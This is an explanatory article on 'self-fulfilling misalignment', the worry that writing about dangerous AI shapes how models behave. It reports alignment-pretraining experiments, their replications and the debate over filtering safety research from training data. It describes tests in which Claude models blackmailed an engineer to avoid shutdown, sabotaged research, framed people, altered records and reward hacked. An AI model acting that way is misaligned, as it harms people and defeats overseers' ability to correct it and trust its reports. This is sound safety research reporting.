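- The forecaster could earn points when the patient recovers, plus a small bonus for an accurate forecast of the chosen treatment. As long as the bonus is small enough, misleading the doctor no longer pays. But someone has to know roughly how different the treatments are to set the bonus, and the forecaster now has a stake in what happens.

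The last remedy calls for a different kind of AI system. A system that only predicts is appealing partly because it has no reason to favor recovery. Rewarding it for recoveries would give it a reason to recommend the better treatment, but also to influence the results by any other available means, including ones its designers had not thought of.

Rubi Hudson (2025) instead makes forecasters compete, so that one can gain only what another loses. If two forecasters both know B's chance of success, neither gains by steering the doctor to B, because both predict it equally well. This works less well if one forecaster knows more than the other, because the better-informed one could gain by steering the doctor towards whichever treatment its rival understands least.

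## Whether what is written about AI shapes how AI behaves

People also make predictions about AI systems, and AI systems learn from what people write. Novels and films often show machines that turn on their makers, and safety researchers publish detailed warnings that real systems might do the same. Some researchers worry that this writing could help cause the behaviour it describes. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this possibility *self-fulfilling misalignment*. An AI system is *misaligned* when it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them to prevent a shutdown.

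### How a description could reach its subject

A language model is a program that predicts text. In *pretraining*, developers give it an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to better predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If computers in many stories refuse to be switched off, the model learns that a refusal is likely in such a story.

In *post-training*, developers teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions. They may also begin its instructions with "You are an AI assistant." The model then produces what it has learned to expect from an AI assistant. In a situation that post-training did not cover, it may rely mainly on what it read about AI systems. It could resist a shutdown without any wish to survive, because AI systems in the stories it learned from usually do.

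A story about a murderous computer can affect a model without anyone believing it, unlike the rumour in Merton's bank story, which people believe and act on. The story's author knows it is fiction, but a company collects it along with billions of other pages, and training on it changes the model's parameters. Popper's Oedipus effect is broad enough to include this. Hacking's looping effects are similar, but a patient can reject a diagnosis, whereas a model learns about AI before it becomes an assistant. Developers can also choose what a model is trained on, while nobody could choose what the bank's depositors heard.

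To tell whether a warning about AI influenced a model or was simply accurate, researchers have to change the text they give the model and keep everything else the same.

### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI and hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which took out about 9 percent of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems misbehaved in one set of documents and behaved well in the other. Language models wrote both sets as news articles, research papers, film plots and other kinds of text.

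The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as survival or more resources. A model's misalignment score was the percentage of questions on which it picked that action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the questions.

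The invented documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents to match the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material, so these questions test whether a model learned anything beyond the situations it had read about.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
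|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent | 41 percent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent | 31 percent |
| Added text about misbehaving AI | 51 percent | 40 percent | 27 percent |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The added documents were invented, so they could not simply have been accurate. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is therefore good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers. The change also appeared on the textbook questions, which involved situations the documents did not cover.

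The evidence that ordinary web text does harm is weaker. The model trained on ordinary text chose answers by their position more often than the others did. A model that always picked the first answer would score 50 percent, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so some of this model's 45 percent may reflect confusion rather than a picture of AI as dangerous. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the score by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones.

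That text had a much larger effect when it came last. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in an extra stage, the final 1 percent of this training, the score rose to about 74 percent on the article questions and 68 percent on the textbook ones. Adding documents about well-behaved AI at the same stage reduced both scores to about 1 percent.

### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on roughly 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI shrank from 36 points to 29. Telling the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" lowered their scores to 34 and 9 percent, respectively.

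The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout ended up with a lower misalignment score than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But a model trained on similar documents last still scored about 48 percent after post-training. If writing about dangerous AI is self-fulfilling, the effect depends heavily on when in training the model encounters it.

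This post-training was simpler than what leading companies use. Its safety examples mostly taught models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and few dealt with deception or the pursuit of power. The researchers also tested OLMo 2, a model of similar size that had not been trained on their documents, and it scored 13 percent under the same conditions. OLMo 2's developers used different data and methods, so the comparison cannot show why it did well, but a model can evidently score low without special text about good AI.

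The researchers could afford to train each version only once, at about $35,000 a run, so they could not check how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The added text about good AI also slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already found a related effect in 2025. Its researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that Claude often *reward hacks*, or cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task, and another on documents saying that Claude never does this. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, reports that the first model cheated more when it had the chance, but that post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the difference.

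Anthropic later offered a similar explanation for a more alarming result. In one test, Claude manages a company's email and learns that Kyle, the man about to shut Claude down, is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account for the public, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials.

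In the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to discourage it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the test the model could act on its own, for example by sending email. They think Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave.

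Three findings support this. When the researchers ran a smaller version of their usual post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly, which would be surprising if the training were rewarding it. In a related test of sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had taught good behaviour to a character called Claude more than to AIs in general. Finally, training a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

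None of this shows that stories about evil AI caused the behaviour, because good stories could correct behaviour that came from elsewhere. Web text is also full of human blackmailers, whom a model could imitate just as well. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic sounded surer on X, where it said it believed the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Testing this would require pretraining a model without that text, as Tice and colleagues did with a much smaller model.

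### What changed Claude's behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training. The first three rows below give Claude Sonnet 4's average on three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The last row comes from a different experiment that tested only blackmail, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

| Training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
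|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22 percent | 15 percent |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 22 percent | about 3 percent |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 22 percent | about 1 percent |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories about good AIs | 65 percent | 19 percent |

The examples in the first row closely resembled the tests and always showed the right choice, yet they helped little. Adding the reasons for the choice helped far more. The advice examples worked even better, although they showed an AI advising a person who faced the dilemma. There were about 3 million tokens of advice examples, while it took about 85 million tokens of the examples in the second row to bring the rate down to 1 percent. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19 percent when the researchers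 left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, the document that sets out Anthropic's principles for it.

Only the last row concerns text that might make itself true, since that text describes what Claude and other AIs are like. The result supports the idea that such descriptions matter, but the other rows show that Anthropic could get large improvements without them. The researchers are also unsure why the stories work. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and the stories may work simply because the AI in them is kind.

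Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion, but these improved their model's behavior much less than the documents about high-stakes choices did. Those documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test. Or the model may have been too small to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a question about its own shutdown.

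Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Some of this came from training Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like situations.

### Larger models and other tests

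In March 2026 OpenAI published a partial replication, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, with mixed results. OpenAI trained one model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. It trained a third on neither set. It then trained all three to solve mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

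On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most of OpenAI's seven conversation tests, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test, the model trained on text about bad AI behaved best. The three models had similar averages on tests that required them to carry out tasks, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating.

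Models that simply copied the AIs they read about would probably not behave better after reading about bad AI. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made good and bad conduct more prominent. Similarly, a talk on plagiarism might make students more careful whether its examples are honest students or cheats. If this is right, text about AI still affects how models behave, but warnings about bad behaviour don't tend to cause it.

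Later training can also override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They gave a model with about 110 billion parameters 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow a fairness charter. Then they trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That fell to 13 percent when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter.

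The model could still describe the charter, and it endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The difference may lie in what the later training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with their documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, and some of Baines and colleagues' examples contradicted the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*,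 found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents about their principles they had been trained on first. Text about AI seems to affect a model's behaviour most where later training doesn't determine what that behaviour should be.

### Whether the model thinks it is a story

Most of these tests are themselves fiction, with invented people such as Kyle, and a model that recognises this may just be continuing the story. Training it on stories in which AIs behave well could then change how it writes stories without changing what it would do with a real person's email. OpenAI raises a related worry that documents about AI safety might teach models to recognise tests instead of making them behave better everywhere.

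The Next Web (2026) argues that role-playing is not much of an excuse for a model's misbehavior, because the harm is the same. This is true of any model that cannot tell a real office from an invented one. But the role-playing explanation still helps predict when a model will misbehave, since it implies that dramatic situations are riskier than dull ones.

Better results on the original blackmail tests do not settle this question. After those results had improved, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog simulated workplaces in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

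Developers also do much of the evaluation of their own models. Anthropic wrote Claude's training text, chose most of the tests and reported the scores, and it acknowledges that its checks cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations it has not tried. Even in the study by Tice and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and specified which answers counted as misaligned, though the researchers checked the questions with a model from another company. OpenAI's replication is valuable partly because OpenAI was testing someone else's idea and published a disappointing result.

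Publishing a test creates a problem because later models may be trained on text about it. For Anthropic's blackmail scenario, that text may describe the scenario itself, the models that failed it and the answer Anthropic wanted. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately experimented on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic publicly described the scenario.

### Whether to filter out the warnings

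If warnings about AI make models worse, companies could remove them from training data. Tice and colleagues' results give this some support, since removing most text about AI cut the misalignment score by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. The average score for general ability fell only from 49 to 48 percent. But adding text about good AI while keeping the warnings reduced misalignment much more, bringing the score on the article questions down to 9 percent. Doing both brought it down to 4 percent.

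Some people want to remove safety research from training data for a different reason. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out documents that could teach a model how it works inside or how people try to detect misaligned systems. A misaligned model could use this information to avoid detection even if it doesn't imitate what it reads. Tice and colleagues also think it may be worthwhile to filter out details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

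Filtering training data has drawbacks that tests of general ability would miss. A model trained on almost nothing about AI risk would be less useful to a safety researcher or to an official drafting a law about AI. It might also have learned little about how an AI should behave. On a personality test, Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored higher for traits such as narcissism than the model trained on ordinary text, probably because its answers were closer to guesses.

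A filter may also fail to remove the idea. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, models can combine individually harmless clues and infer a whole character from them. A filter that judges each document separately could let all the clues through.

Another proposal is to stop publishing some warnings. *Consider keeping your threat models private* advises people who think of a new way AI could go wrong to tell only those who can act on it, so that the idea stays out of training data. The post accepts that this would make it harder for researchers outside the main organisations to work on the most serious risks. It also gives reasons to worry less, including the very large amount of text that Anthropic needed for its 2025 result on reward hacking.

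The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* inspired the question about designing a successor, rejects the idea that people should stop writing about such risks. It argues that one more story makes almost no difference and that post-training matters far more than pretraining. The first argument is reasonable for a single essay, but less so for thousands of them together. The second is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which pretraining shaped the model's behavior where post-training had not.

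The group's practical advice does not depend on either point. If warnings turn out to do harm, AI companies can leave them out of training data, or add examples of AIs behaving well, and people can still read and argue about the warnings. This would be much easier than persuading everyone who writes about AI to keep quiet, but it relies on companies to do the filtering, and a warning that one company removes may still reach another company's model.
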